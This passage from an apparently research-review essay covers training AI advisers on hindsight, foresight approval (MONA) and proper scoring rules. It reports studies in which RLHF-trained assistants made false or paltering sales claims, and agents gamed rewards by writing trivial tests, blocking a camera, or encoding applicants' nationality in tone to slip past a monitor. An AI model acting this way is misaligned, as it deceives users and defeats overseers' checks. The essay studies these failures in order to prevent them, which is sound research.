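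Liang and colleagues read these results as evidence that honesty learned in the shop carries over to other tasks. The harm from immediate feedback is easier to believe than the benefit from hindsight, because there is other evidence that narrow training can do broad damage. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites experiments by Betley et al. in which models fine-tuned on narrow, unsafe data began to behave harmfully or deceptively in unrelated areas. The benefit from hindsight is smaller, and it is unclear why training on television shopping should improve judgments about privacy. Any further training that rewards careful reading of a list of facts could produce part of that benefit. Training a third assistant directly on correct answers about the products would help to separate that effect from the effect of hindsight.

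### How the assistants trained on ratings mislead

In July 2025, members of the same group published *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a closer study of the harm from training on immediate feedback. The paper uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. The researchers took the assistants that the RLHS study had trained on immediate feedback and varied the information they had about the cheapest of the three products. That product had the feature the customer wanted in a third of the 3,600 scenarios and lacked it in another third. In the remaining third, it was unclear from the listing whether the product had the feature.

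| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed it was present, before RLHF | Claimed it was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, Llama-3-8B told customers that the product had the feature in about two-thirds of the cases where its own information showed that it didn't. It made the claim even more often when the listing didn't mention the feature. The odds of a false assurance rose about 21-fold in that case and about 16-fold when the product lacked the feature.

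This could mean that training had muddled the assistant's grasp of the facts. To check, the study estimated the assistant's belief separately from its claims, by asking it a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability it gave to each answer. The Bullshit Index is then

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where p is the probability that the assistant gives to a statement, y is 1 if it asserts the statement to the customer and 0 if it asserts the opposite, and r is the correlation between them. An honest assistant scores near 0. So does a consistent liar, because its claims still depend on its beliefs, only in reverse. An assistant that makes the same cheerful claims whatever it believes scores near 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.216 to 0.355. The assistant's beliefs still tracked the facts reasonably well, but they had much less effect on what it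 told customers.

This finding bears on Christiano's argument that an evaluator who knows what the AI knows doesn't need hindsight. For these small models, a multiple-choice question reveals at least roughly what they know. An evaluator could in principle compare this estimate of the model's knowledge with its sales pitch and penalize any mismatch immediately, without simulating the outcome. *Machine Bullshit* uses the estimate only for measurement. If developers trained on it, the assistant might learn to answer the multiple-choice question misleadingly too.

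The study also counted four kinds of misleading language. Paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, increased the most after RLHF, by 57.8%. An example is praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Unsupported claims rose by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8%, and vague qualifiers such as "may help" by 26.8%. The increases were smaller outside the shop. Each kind rose by between 8% and 10% on BullshitEval, a new set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant.

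A language model counted how often each form appeared, and people who judged the same texts hardly agreed on what qualified as each form. The model matched their majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time. The counts are therefore less reliable than the table's figures for false claims, which the study could check against a known feature.

Paltering also did more harm to customers after RLHF. With the other three forms held fixed, an answer that paltered lowered the customer's true utility by 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 afterwards, on a scale from −1 to 1. Hindsight should catch paltering that leads the customer to buy something unsuitable, because the simulated result will show this even if every sentence was true. It is less likely to catch paltering that leads her to overpay for something suitable, as with the $950 dishwasher. *Machine Bullshit* doesn't show how much paltering remains after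 hindsight training, since none of the models it compares had that training.

### Where the experiments are easier than real advice

The researchers wrote the shop's feature table, so they could calculate true utility exactly, and the world model only had to match a purchase to a requirement. No such table exists for a person deciding whether to change careers, or for a model simulating how the change will go. The results therefore support hindsight simulation most strongly for advice about facts that someone could look up.

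The outcomes also arrive in a single step. The customer buys a television, learns one thing and gives her feedback. She doesn't use the television for a year, change her mind about 8K, or go back to the assistant to ask what to do next. The theorem behind RLHS concerns how accuracy improves as the evaluator watches for longer, and experiments with one-step outcomes do not test this.

Partial hindsight misses false claims that lead a customer to buy nothing. A customer who buys a product because the assistant wrongly said it had the feature she wanted will find out, but one who leaves because it wrongly said no product had the feature won't. In one sample conversation from the research, a customer wanted a cordless vacuum cleaner, and the chatbot told her that two models weren't cordless because the listing didn't specify their power type. She bought nothing, so she couldn't learn from the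 outcome whether either model was cordless.

Training that penalizes false hope but not false discouragement could make an assistant too pessimistic. The measure of true utility would hardly reveal this, because buying nothing always scores 0, even when a suitable product was available. One remedy would be to score customers who leave without buying lower if the shop stocks a suitable product than if it doesn't. Oracle hindsight would also reveal the mistake, provided someone knew whether the shop had a suitable product.

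The same 70B model played the customer and simulated the outcome, so its quirks could affect both. Liang and colleagues tested it as a stand-in for people, and it chose the store most people preferred in all ten scenarios. However, simulated buyers in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) matched real ones only 61.6% of the time.

The assistants were small, and Llama-2 dates from 2023. A stronger assistant might give better advice under any kind of training, since it should be able to read a table of features easily. But it might also find subtler ways to please an evaluator who sees only one consequence. Failures like the dishwasher one would be worth looking for in larger models.

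All of the RLHS results and *Machine Bullshit* come from overlapping teams, with four researchers in common. An independent replication would take little compute by the standards of the field. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned each assistant in a day or two on a single graphics processor, and generating the comparisons took a little over two days. The most useful replication would use a current model, more than ten scenarios with real people, and a penalty for turning customers away from products that would have suited them.

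### Other training on simulated users and outcomes

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) applies a similar idea to society as a whole. A language model acts as the world model and projects the possible consequences of a piece of advice to identify undesirable outcomes. If the advice concerns economic policy, for example, the world model might project changes in employment or public opinion. Developers then use the projections to adjust the model that gave the advice.

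Simulating the effects of policy advice on society comes closer to the cases where hindsight would be most valuable, because a policy's harms can take years to appear. It is also much harder to check, because no table lists what a policy will do to employment. The simulation has to start from the advice, so a persuasive account of the policy's benefits could bias the forecast. RLHS avoids that problem by giving its world model the customer's purchase without the sales pitch. A societal simulation could do something similar if it took only a bare description of the proposed policy.

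Much work with simulated users still trains on their immediate reactions. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user rates each of the assistant's replies in the first person, and training maximizes the average rating across the conversation. Every version of the small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained this way did better than the original when another model checked its answers against a list of the task's requirements. This doesn't conflict with the result from the shop, because a checklist covers what an answer contains, which a user can often judge on the spot, but not what happens to someone who acts on the answer.

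*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, uses a limited form of real hindsight, the user's next message. When that message shows that an answer was unsatisfactory, the model can often produce a better one. The method works out how the model would have answered if it had already seen the message, then trains it to answer that way without seeing it. Training on real conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, improved results on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following.

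Follow-up messages take very little effort to collect and don't require a world model to simulate them. They suit errors that a user notices within minutes, such as code that doesn't run. They work less well for errors that surface later, since someone like the television buyer would probably send a thank-you before discovering the problem.

These projects don't address a person's wellbeing over months. Anderson and colleagues argued in 2026 that existing alignment approaches don't train for it, and they compared what it would cost to do so. Their example is a person who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting reply looks fine by itself, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation.

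The proposed signal that takes the least effort to collect is a score for each reply, based on habits that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the person tolerate uncertainty. Researchers would first have to show that those habits predict the outcomes that matter. The proposal that takes the most effort is to follow people over time and prefer the conversations that end in less regret. A third proposal, between the two in effort, is a model that learns to predict how a conversation will turn out from its early part.

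That predictor would serve some of the same functions as a world model. Unlike a world model, though, it has to read the conversation, including everything the assistant has said to make things sound promising. Training an assistant on its predictions would therefore reward it for writing whatever makes them more favorable.

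## The argument for judging the plan before it is carried out

The theorem behind RLHS supports having the evaluator watch for longer, because she doesn't have to forecast the consequences she sees. The opposing view is that the agent can learn to arrange any consequence that counts towards its score. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, turns this view into a training method. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains an agent one action at a time on foresight approval, which doesn't depend on what actually happens afterwards. The overseer who gives this approval takes the evaluator's role and can be a person, a model or a research team.

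### Why later rewards teach tricks

Farquhar and colleagues call it single-step reward hacking when one undesired action earns a high score by itself. The overclaiming adviser does this, because the pitch alone wins the rating. In multi-step reward hacking, the high score depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. In one of their experiments, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, so it can write trivial tests that a trivial program will pass.

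Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that come after it. At step i, the agent learns to maximize

r_i + γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + …

where r_i is the reward at step i and γ is the discount factor. Suppose, with invented figures and γ = 1, that an overseer gives 0.1 for any set of correct tests, and the program then earns the share of those tests that it passes.

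| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program, one step later | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Credit to test-writing under ordinary RL | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Credit to test-writing under MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary RL pushes the agent towards trivial tests even though the overseer is right that every test is correct. She may never notice that the tests are trivial, and developers who fix the reward only after someone spots bad behaviour won't fix it in that case. Training against a detector can make the problem worse. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns it can make money by emailing malicious code. If its reward drops when a scanner detects the code, ordinary RL may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

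The other example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which top players first took for a blunder. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward is flawed, a baffling strategy that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and the overseer can't tell which.

### Training one step at a time

A MONA agent learns to maximize only

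r_i + A_i

where A_i is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Developers can keep their usual training algorithm. They cut each recorded episode into single steps and add the approval to each step's reward before updating the model.

The agent can still follow a long plan. In *MONA*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two kinds of foresight. One comes from optimization, where the algorithm discovers which early actions lead to later reward. The other comes from the reward itself, where a person decides which actions look useful. The MONA method relies entirely on the second kind, which the overseer provides. An agent that books a trip would learn to compare flights first because the overseer can see why that helps.

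An agent has a control incentive over something if it could raise its score by controlling that thing directly. The paper also proves that an ordinary RL agent has such an incentive over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the state that its action produces and the reward and approval for that step.

Cutting off later rewards would achieve nothing if the overseer based her approval on the final result, because that result would still affect the reward for the earlier step. MONA allows her to hold a prediction market, commission a long study or read the agent's explanation of its plan, but not to use step rewards derived from outcomes. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses what is known after an episode ends to divide the credit among its steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports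 that training on final answers alone can improve a model's ability to judge individual steps. Feedback from either method would break MONA's rule.

### The three environments

In the two experiments with language models, ordinary RL and MONA used the same rewards for the same steps. They differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. Both experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent.

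In the programming experiment, the agent read a problem in plain English, wrote ten tests and then wrote the code. A fixed copy of the model rated the tests for correctness but, by design, not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model, Gemini, was already good at such problems, so the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this probably affected learning in subtle ways.

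After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent was cheating heavily. When asked to sort a list, it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and ten identical tests, each using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order. It scored well on its own tests but badly on a separate set that it never saw in training. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests and better on the separate set, and this pattern held across ten runs of each method.

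MONA didn't reward thorough tests, though, since any correct set earned the same reward, as in the table. The rating may even have slightly favoured easy tests, because hard ones are easier to get wrong. The MONA agent's tests were probably broader because the untrained model already wrote reasonable tests and nothing in training pushed it to stop.

The loan experiment is about hidden reasoning. The agent rewrote a loan application as a summary and then, seeing only that summary, accepted or rejected the applicant. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time, since the correct decision was to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The agent was supposed to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalized summaries that mentioned it or hinted at it. Each decision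 earned +1 if it matched the records and −1 if it didn't, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Ordinary RL exceeded that ceiling with almost no penalties from the monitor. The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. In a summary for a Welsh teacher with $61,468 of income and $61,113 of expenses, it described her debts as very low. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned of an extremely low margin that needed careful consideration. Changing applicants' nationalities in this way greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but left the MONA agent's, which was close to 0.4, about the same.

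In one run of this experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid nationality in its tone, probably because Gemini tended not to mention it even before training. The monitor's approval therefore contributed little to the protection. The result supports optimizing each step alone, but it hardly tests whether an overseer's foresight can guide an agent through a task.

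The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which the agent must push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two and collect twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives final rates from data the DeepMind team released for its neural-network agents. The ordinary RL agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. MONA also corrected an agent that started out cheating every time, so it does more than steer exploration away from cheating.

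The researchers based the approval in this environment on a solution they had already computed for the reward they really wanted, which no overseer of an unfamiliar task has. When they added noise to the approval, the agent performed well only with a longer optimization horizon, in which more of the later rewards counted towards each action. Longer horizons also made cheating more common.

In another environment, which the team left out of the main paper, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways to collude, including coding their price limits into their opening bids, but always returned to honest competition. At least at this scale, ordinary RL doesn't find every multi-step trick that would increase reward.

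### What it costs in performance

A MONA agent will usually earn less of the reward that developers can measure, because it doesn't try to maximize the total. Farquhar and colleagues prove two results that limit this loss. If the approval equals the reward that an ideal agent would go on to collect, MONA finds the best possible policy. If it equals the reward that the overseer would collect by taking over after this step, the MONA agent does at least as well as the overseer from every starting point. This is because at each step the agent chooses the best action given that the overseer takes over next, and the overseer's own choice is always among the options. So a MONA agent can outperform its overseer. But both results assume exact forecasts and measure success by the stated reward, including its flaws.

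For step-by-step rewards to do no harm, whatever maximizes their total must also maximize the final outcome (*Agentic In-Context Learning*, 2026). If the step rewards rank a worse action above a better one, the agent will choose the worse one, and if they tie, it may. The paper also describes a way to add intermediate rewards that is guaranteed not to change which actions are best for the outcome. This is useful when the outcome reward is right, but in the programming experiment the best action for the measured outcome was to write trivial tests, so the method would have preserved the cheating.

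In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues suggested trying better monitoring before MONA. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of the day, which they thought were too weak for undetected tricks to do much harm, but suggested it for cases where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable. They expected MONA to rule out strategies like AlphaGo's Move 37, because no overseer would have approved the move in advance.

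### When approval came from a rollout

Forecasting is hard, and an obvious shortcut is to let the episode finish and look at the result. The overseer can have a different model finish the task, to avoid teaching the agent to set things up for its later self. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment. The agent wrote its summary, and a frozen model, which training didn't change, read it and accepted or rejected the applicant. The return from that decision, +1 or −1 depending on the records, served as the approval for the summary, and the agent still optimized only one step.

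The summarizer quickly learned to exploit the frozen model by writing gloomier summaries for English applicants and warmer ones for Welsh applicants. The frozen model had no instructions to look for a code, but it responded to the tone of the summaries. On average, a neutral summary could earn at most 0.4, while one whose tone gave away the nationality could earn up to 1. The usual test, changing only the nationality, confirmed that nationality was driving the decisions. When the approval was a model's rating of the summary, nationality did not drive the decisions.

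Farquhar and colleagues describe this as the return of multi-step reward hacking, but in an appendix they describe a very similar strategy as a single-step hack. Early in training, the ordinary RL agent also wrote summaries that worked on an untrained reader, and only later developed a code that it could read better than the frozen model could. By that standard, the agent in the rollout experiment could succeed without a partner, using one manipulative summary and a suggestible reader. This is close to what the overclaiming adviser does to the buyer.

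The experiment also depends on a bad outcome measure. The records tied acceptance to nationality, and the rollout passed that flaw on to the summary. If the records had rewarded only sound lending, the same rollout would probably have rewarded clear summaries. The result shows that approval computed from outcomes carries over the flaws in the outcome measure, even when the agent looks only one step ahead. Liang and colleagues got better results from simulated futures in a shop where the assistant could not change which features a television had.

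Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at her approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how she would finish the task herself after this action | She rejects good plans that she couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | She misses consequences that she can't foresee |
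| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may expect a trick to pay and not tell her about it |
| Finishes the task herself, in a simulator or for real, and scores the result | The agent can nudge her into completing its trick |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The agent can learn any trick that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish for real | This is ordinary RL |

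They used the second method for their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. Nobody has yet measured how safety changes along the whole list.

The safety of foresight approval doesn't come from accurate forecasting, as the prediction market shows. A perfect forecaster of the loan agent's score would give a loaded summary the same high approval it would get if the plan were carried out. An overseer protects against a trick when she doesn't foresee it, and so can't reward it, or when she foresees it and objects. Traders provide neither protection if they notice the loaded tone, expect the loan decision to match the records, and report only a high price.

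### Where the idea came from

MONA and hindsight feedback both go back to the approval-directed agents that Christiano described on Arbital. Farquhar and colleagues kept the overseer's judgment but ruled out the use of hindsight, which Christiano was willing to allow. They describe his proposal as a similar conceptual target, which they put into a testable form.

A second source is decoupled approval, which avoids rewarding an agent for interfering with its own ratings. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent draw two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one, asks the user to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. Suppose useful work deserves a rating of 1 and pressing a certain button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating. An agent that asks about the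 action it has just taken learns that the button is worth 10 and work is worth 1. If it instead asks about an independently chosen action, and presses the button half the time, the button adds an average of 5 points to the ratings of both actions. Work then averages 6 and the button averages 5, so the agent learns to work.

The proof requires that interference shift every rating by the same amount. An assistant that puts its user in a generous mood could meet this condition, but an adviser who persuades a buyer that one television is wonderful would not, because that raises only the rating for recommending that television. Uesato and colleagues also assume that the user judges actions accurately. Under those assumptions, the method worked in REALab, a 3D environment built for studying tampering, where standard RL agents tampered and decoupled agents did not.

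The third source is process supervision, which means giving feedback on how an agent works instead of on its results. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published by the research organization Ought in 2022, compares two ways to build a business adviser. The first is to train a system on returns, so that it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. The second is to train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help her evaluate them thoroughly. The paper gives two reasons to prefer the second method. It can be used for tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy, where outcomes aren't available, and in the long term a powerful system trained this way would have no outcome measure to game.

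Much of the later work on process supervision was about getting right answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reviews studies in which reward models that scored each step of a solution picked out correct solutions better than models that scored only the final answer. However, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step-by-step feedback can produce long, unnecessary chains of reasoning. Such feedback also doesn't stop multi-step tricks by itself. The ordinary RL agents in the programming and loan experiments had feedback on every step and still cheated, because later rewards also reinforced the earlier steps.

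### Can the agent persuade the overseer?

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't solve the problem of the overclaiming adviser. A MONA agent still has an incentive to control the approval it gets, including by making a plan sound better than it is. They name sycophancy as something MONA can't fix and note that single-step hacking becomes more likely if the agent can explain its action before the overseer scores it. If the agent's explanation raises the overseer's estimate that the item will suit the buyer from 0.3 to above 0.5, overclaiming scores higher than honest advice. The buyer's later disappointment never corrects that score, so for a single sale, hindsight catches overclaiming that foresight approval misses.

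Farquhar and colleagues expect single-step tricks to be less dangerous than multi-step ones, because one action gives an agent fewer ways to mislead and developers can keep steps small enough to limit the damage from a bad one. They would combine MONA with scalable oversight, which means using tools, often other AI systems, to help overseers judge better. This reasoning seems sound for an agent that clicks links on a web page, but weaker for advice, where one persuasive answer can sell someone the wrong television or talk them out of a treatment, and smaller steps don't make the question easier to judge.

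*Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 post that discusses Christiano's idea and draws on earlier work by Abram Demski, gives a better argument that an overseer who scores plans is hard to manipulate. An agent that maximizes a person's future rating has a reason to brainwash her, but an agent that submits its plans for her to score now does not, because she would give a plan to brainwash her a low score. This protects her from manipulation that the plan describes, but less from manipulation in the description itself, such as presenting an oversold television as the obvious choice. Palod and colleagues found that two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers, so it may help to ask the agent for the case against a plan as well as the case for it.

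According to the same post, a capable agent also considers far more plans than any person could read, so developers must train a model to stand in for the overseer, and that model may differ from her in ways that matter. Heath ran a small test of this, replacing the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with simple classifiers trained to recognize intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat. The pilot used at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, and mostly single runs, so it is weak evidence of what a well-trained stand-in would do.

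The other problem is the overseer's competence. If the agent is inventing new technology, she may not understand its best ideas, and she can't approve what she can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues reply that recognizing a good step is easier than thinking of one, so an agent can propose plans that the overseer would never have found and explain why they would work. This allows a lot of useful work. It excludes plans whose merit shows only in the result, but the researchers accept that loss in order to exclude bad plans that nobody could see through.

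In the discussion under the blog post, a commenter objected that a long training run would find actions that look good to the judges but achieve nothing. One reply was that an overseer who mistakenly approves a click on the wrong link can see the history at the next step and approve going back. The reply also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, since this seemed safe and would prevent silly errors. This small concession to hindsight helps with a wrong link because the error is visible immediately, but it wouldn't catch the buyer's mistake, which only shows up later.

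An overseer who never learns how her forecasts turned out may also stay a poor forecaster. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their methods, their results, both or neither. Accountability for results improved their accuracy. MONA forbids scoring the agent on results, but developers could still score the overseer on the accuracy of her forecasts, using cases that the agent had no part in. If they used the agent's own record instead, she would gradually learn which of its plans earn high rewards, including those that rely on tricks, and her approval of a slanted summary would come to reflect the reward it was likely to earn.

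## Scoring rules, deferred pay and clawbacks as models for delayed reward

Whether an evaluator scores a plan in advance or in hindsight, the agent's score depends on the evaluator's impression. Statisticians and economists have long used another arrangement, in which, before anyone acts, a buyer and her adviser agree on a formula that bases payment on the outcome. The buyer's opinion of the adviser isn't part of the formula.

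### A formula that pays for honest forecasts

Suppose the adviser has to state a probability p that the item will suit the buyer. Later, someone records the outcome o as 1 if it suited her and 0 if it didn't, and the adviser receives

1 − (o − p)²

The squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0) is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. A lower score is better, so subtracting it from 1 turns it into a payment.

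Let b be the adviser's real belief. The adviser expects to receive 1 − (1 − p)² with probability b and 1 − p² with probability 1 − b. The average is

b[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − b)[1 − p²] = 1 − b(1 − b) − (p − b)²

The report p appears only in the last term, which is zero when p equals b and lowers the expected payment otherwise, so the expected payment is highest when the forecaster reports honestly. Statisticians call a payment formula a proper scoring rule if a forecaster maximizes her expected payment by reporting her real belief, and strictly proper if every other report lowers it. The term b(1 − b) is the amount by which uncertainty about the outcome reduces the expected payment, even for an honest report. It is largest when b is one half, where it equals 0.25.

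If the item has a 0.3 chance of suiting the buyer, two reports earn the following.

| | Adviser says 0.3 | Adviser says 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment if the item suits her | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Payment if it doesn't | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Average payment | 0.79 | 0.43 |

An exaggerating adviser can still finish ahead of an honest one by luck in a single sale, but over ten independent sales of such items it does so only about 1% of the time.

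An adviser that sincerely believes the probability is 0.9 also earns an average of 0.43 a sale, although it expects 0.91. A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting maximize the payment a forecaster expects, so it gives this adviser no reason to change its report. The adviser has to correct its belief by learning from payments that keep falling short.

Formulas that look just as fair can fail the test. If the payment is 1 − |o − p|, which uses the gap without squaring it, an adviser that believes 0.6 expects to earn 0.52 by reporting 0.6 and 0.60 by claiming certainty, so the formula rewards overclaiming.

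### What each exaggeration costs

In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage described the whole family of proper rules. Under any proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected payment, plotted against her belief b, is a convex curve, one that bends upwards. For the Brier payment, the curve is 1 − b(1 − b). Any convex curve also yields a proper rule, in which the payments for the two outcomes are the heights at 0 and 1 of the tangent at the reported probability. A forecaster who misreports is paid by the tangent at the wrong point, which lies on or below the curve at her real belief, so she can't expect to earn more than she would by being honest. In 2007 Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery set out the theory for forecasts of almost any kind, such as a full range of possible temperatures.

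The shape of the curve determines how much an adviser loses by exaggerating. Under the Brier payment, exaggerating lowers its expected payment by (p − b)², the squared gap between its stated probability and its belief. But the buyer's decision changes only at one half, so an adviser that believes 0.3 can make the sale by saying 0.51, and loses only 0.04. If it believes 0.45, it loses less than 0.004. A designer who cared most about wrong purchases could choose a curve that bends sharply near one half, so that crossing it lowers the payment more.

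A small penalty for misreporting is enough if the score is the adviser's only reward. But developers might keep the buyer's rating and add the Brier reward, multiplied by a weight w. If the buyer believes the adviser's report p, a report above one half earns a rating of 2p − 1 and loses w(p − b)² from the score, where b is the honest figure. The adviser gains most by adding 1/w to b, up to the limit of 1. When b is below one half, exaggerating earns more than honesty if 1/w is greater than 1 − 2b.

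For an item with a 0.3 chance of suiting her, the weight has to be above 2.5 before the adviser does better by being honest, and for one with a 0.45 chance it has to be above 10. If the item is more likely than not to suit her, the adviser gains by exaggerating a little at any weight. So adding a proper score to an approval reward reduces overclaiming but doesn't eliminate it, and the incentive to overclaim is strongest in close cases.

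### Language models trained on resolved questions

Several projects have trained language models on questions about public events that have since been settled, such as elections or company results, which supply thousands of outcomes at once. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which a model with 14 billion parameters reads a question about a future event and gives one probability. Its reward is −(p − o)², which is the payment above without the constant 1.

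Even this simple design needs a rule for answers that contain no readable probability. One of the paper's two versions gives them −1, the worst possible score. The other gives them −0.25, the score a model would get by always answering one half. An honest forecaster never expects to do worse than −0.25, but a badly overconfident model does worse on average, so under the second version it could raise its reward by giving no readable probability.

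The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a model of this size, trained on proper scores, that matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models. The model was also better calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of a model trained on different scoring rules, using 965 questions held back from training and five forecasts per question. Every trained version had a lower Brier score and a lower calibration error than the original. The improvement in Brier score was significant at the 1% level for the Brier rule, the logarithmic rule (which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened) and two others. It was significant at the 5% level for a rule that gives most weight to probabilities near one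 half. That rule is the closest to what the buyer needs, but it shouldn't be expected to do best on the Brier score, which weighs all probabilities equally.

The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score, and the log-trained model had the best log score and the lowest calibration error. These results are weak evidence for choosing one rule over another, because the models also generated different amounts of text during training, and longer reasoning could account for some of the differences.

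A strictly proper score can still make learning harder. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 forecasting questions, many of which asked for a name or short phrase as well as a confidence. When the model gave an answer with low confidence, being right barely changed its Brier score, so it had little incentive to try on hard questions. Adding a reward for correct answers improved accuracy over the Brier score alone, without worsening the Brier score on validation questions. The added reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it gives the model no incentive to inflate it.

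A reward for correct answers alone is more dangerous if the model's confidence is the probability with which it picks each option. Suppose it picks option a with probability p_a, and c_a is 1 if that option is right and 0 if it isn't. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an open imitation of the training behind Jev, the model that judged actions in the household games, in which the reward for picking a is c_a − p_a. The average push on the model's parameters is then

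Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ log p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (c_a − p_a)²

where ∇ is the direction in which changing the parameters raises a quantity fastest. The model therefore moves, on average, exactly as if it were reducing its Brier score. An option picked with probability 0.9 earns 0.1 when it is right and loses 0.9 when it is wrong, so the reward averages zero only if the option is right nine times in ten. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, p_a drops out of the bracket. An option that is right 70% of the time, more often than any other, then attracts nearly all the probability, and *Narrow Decision Models* accordingly expects such training to produce overconfidence.

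This method also needs to know only whether the chosen option was right, so it suits cases of partial hindsight, such as the shop.

Real forecasting takes place over weeks, as news arrives. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents that forecast the same event on several dates and earn a score for each forecast. It proves that, under its assumptions, the sum of strictly proper scores is also strictly proper, so the best policy reports, on every date, the probability that the evidence available by then supports. Details of the code can break this result, though. Developers often put a floor under the probability used in the logarithmic score, because a forecaster who gave zero to what happened would otherwise receive an infinite penalty. With a floor, reporting zero for an unlikely outcome is penalized no more than reporting the floor value, so the forecaster can move that probability to a likelier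 outcome and expect a higher score.

Most of these projects train on past events. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses live questions. The agent searches the web, states a probability and receives its negative Brier score as a reward after the question resolves. Over eight consecutive days of training, accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally rose. Eight days is enough to show that the training loop works, but short for learning about events that unfold more slowly than daily news.

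*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cautions that a model's pretraining data may include reports of the resolved events it is tested on, which would make its forecasts look better than they are. It also notes that one system, trained on tens of thousands of questions written from news stories, has not been tested in expert tournaments or with real-money bets. It adds that researchers need to compare proper-score training with adjusting the model's probabilities afterwards, using equal data and computing power, before they can credit the training with a gain in calibration.

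The experiments also score only the forecast, so an adviser could give the buyer an honest probability of 0.3 alongside reasons to ignore it and still receive the full reward.

### Why firms pay late

Few jobs produce a forecast that someone can score. The quality of a loan officer's work becomes clear when borrowers repay or default, so the usual way to reward it is to delay pay. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2014) considers an agent with two tasks, acquiring business and diligence. The employer can see success at once in the first but only gradually in the second. An AI adviser rewarded according to customer ratings is in a similar position, since the ratings measure how well it won the customer over.

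Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, asked when an employer should pay a worker. Waiting gives the employer more signals about what the worker did, and its value depends on how much better those signals distinguish good work from bad. But the worker would rather have the money sooner and may need it to live on, so the employer ends up paying more to make up for the wait.

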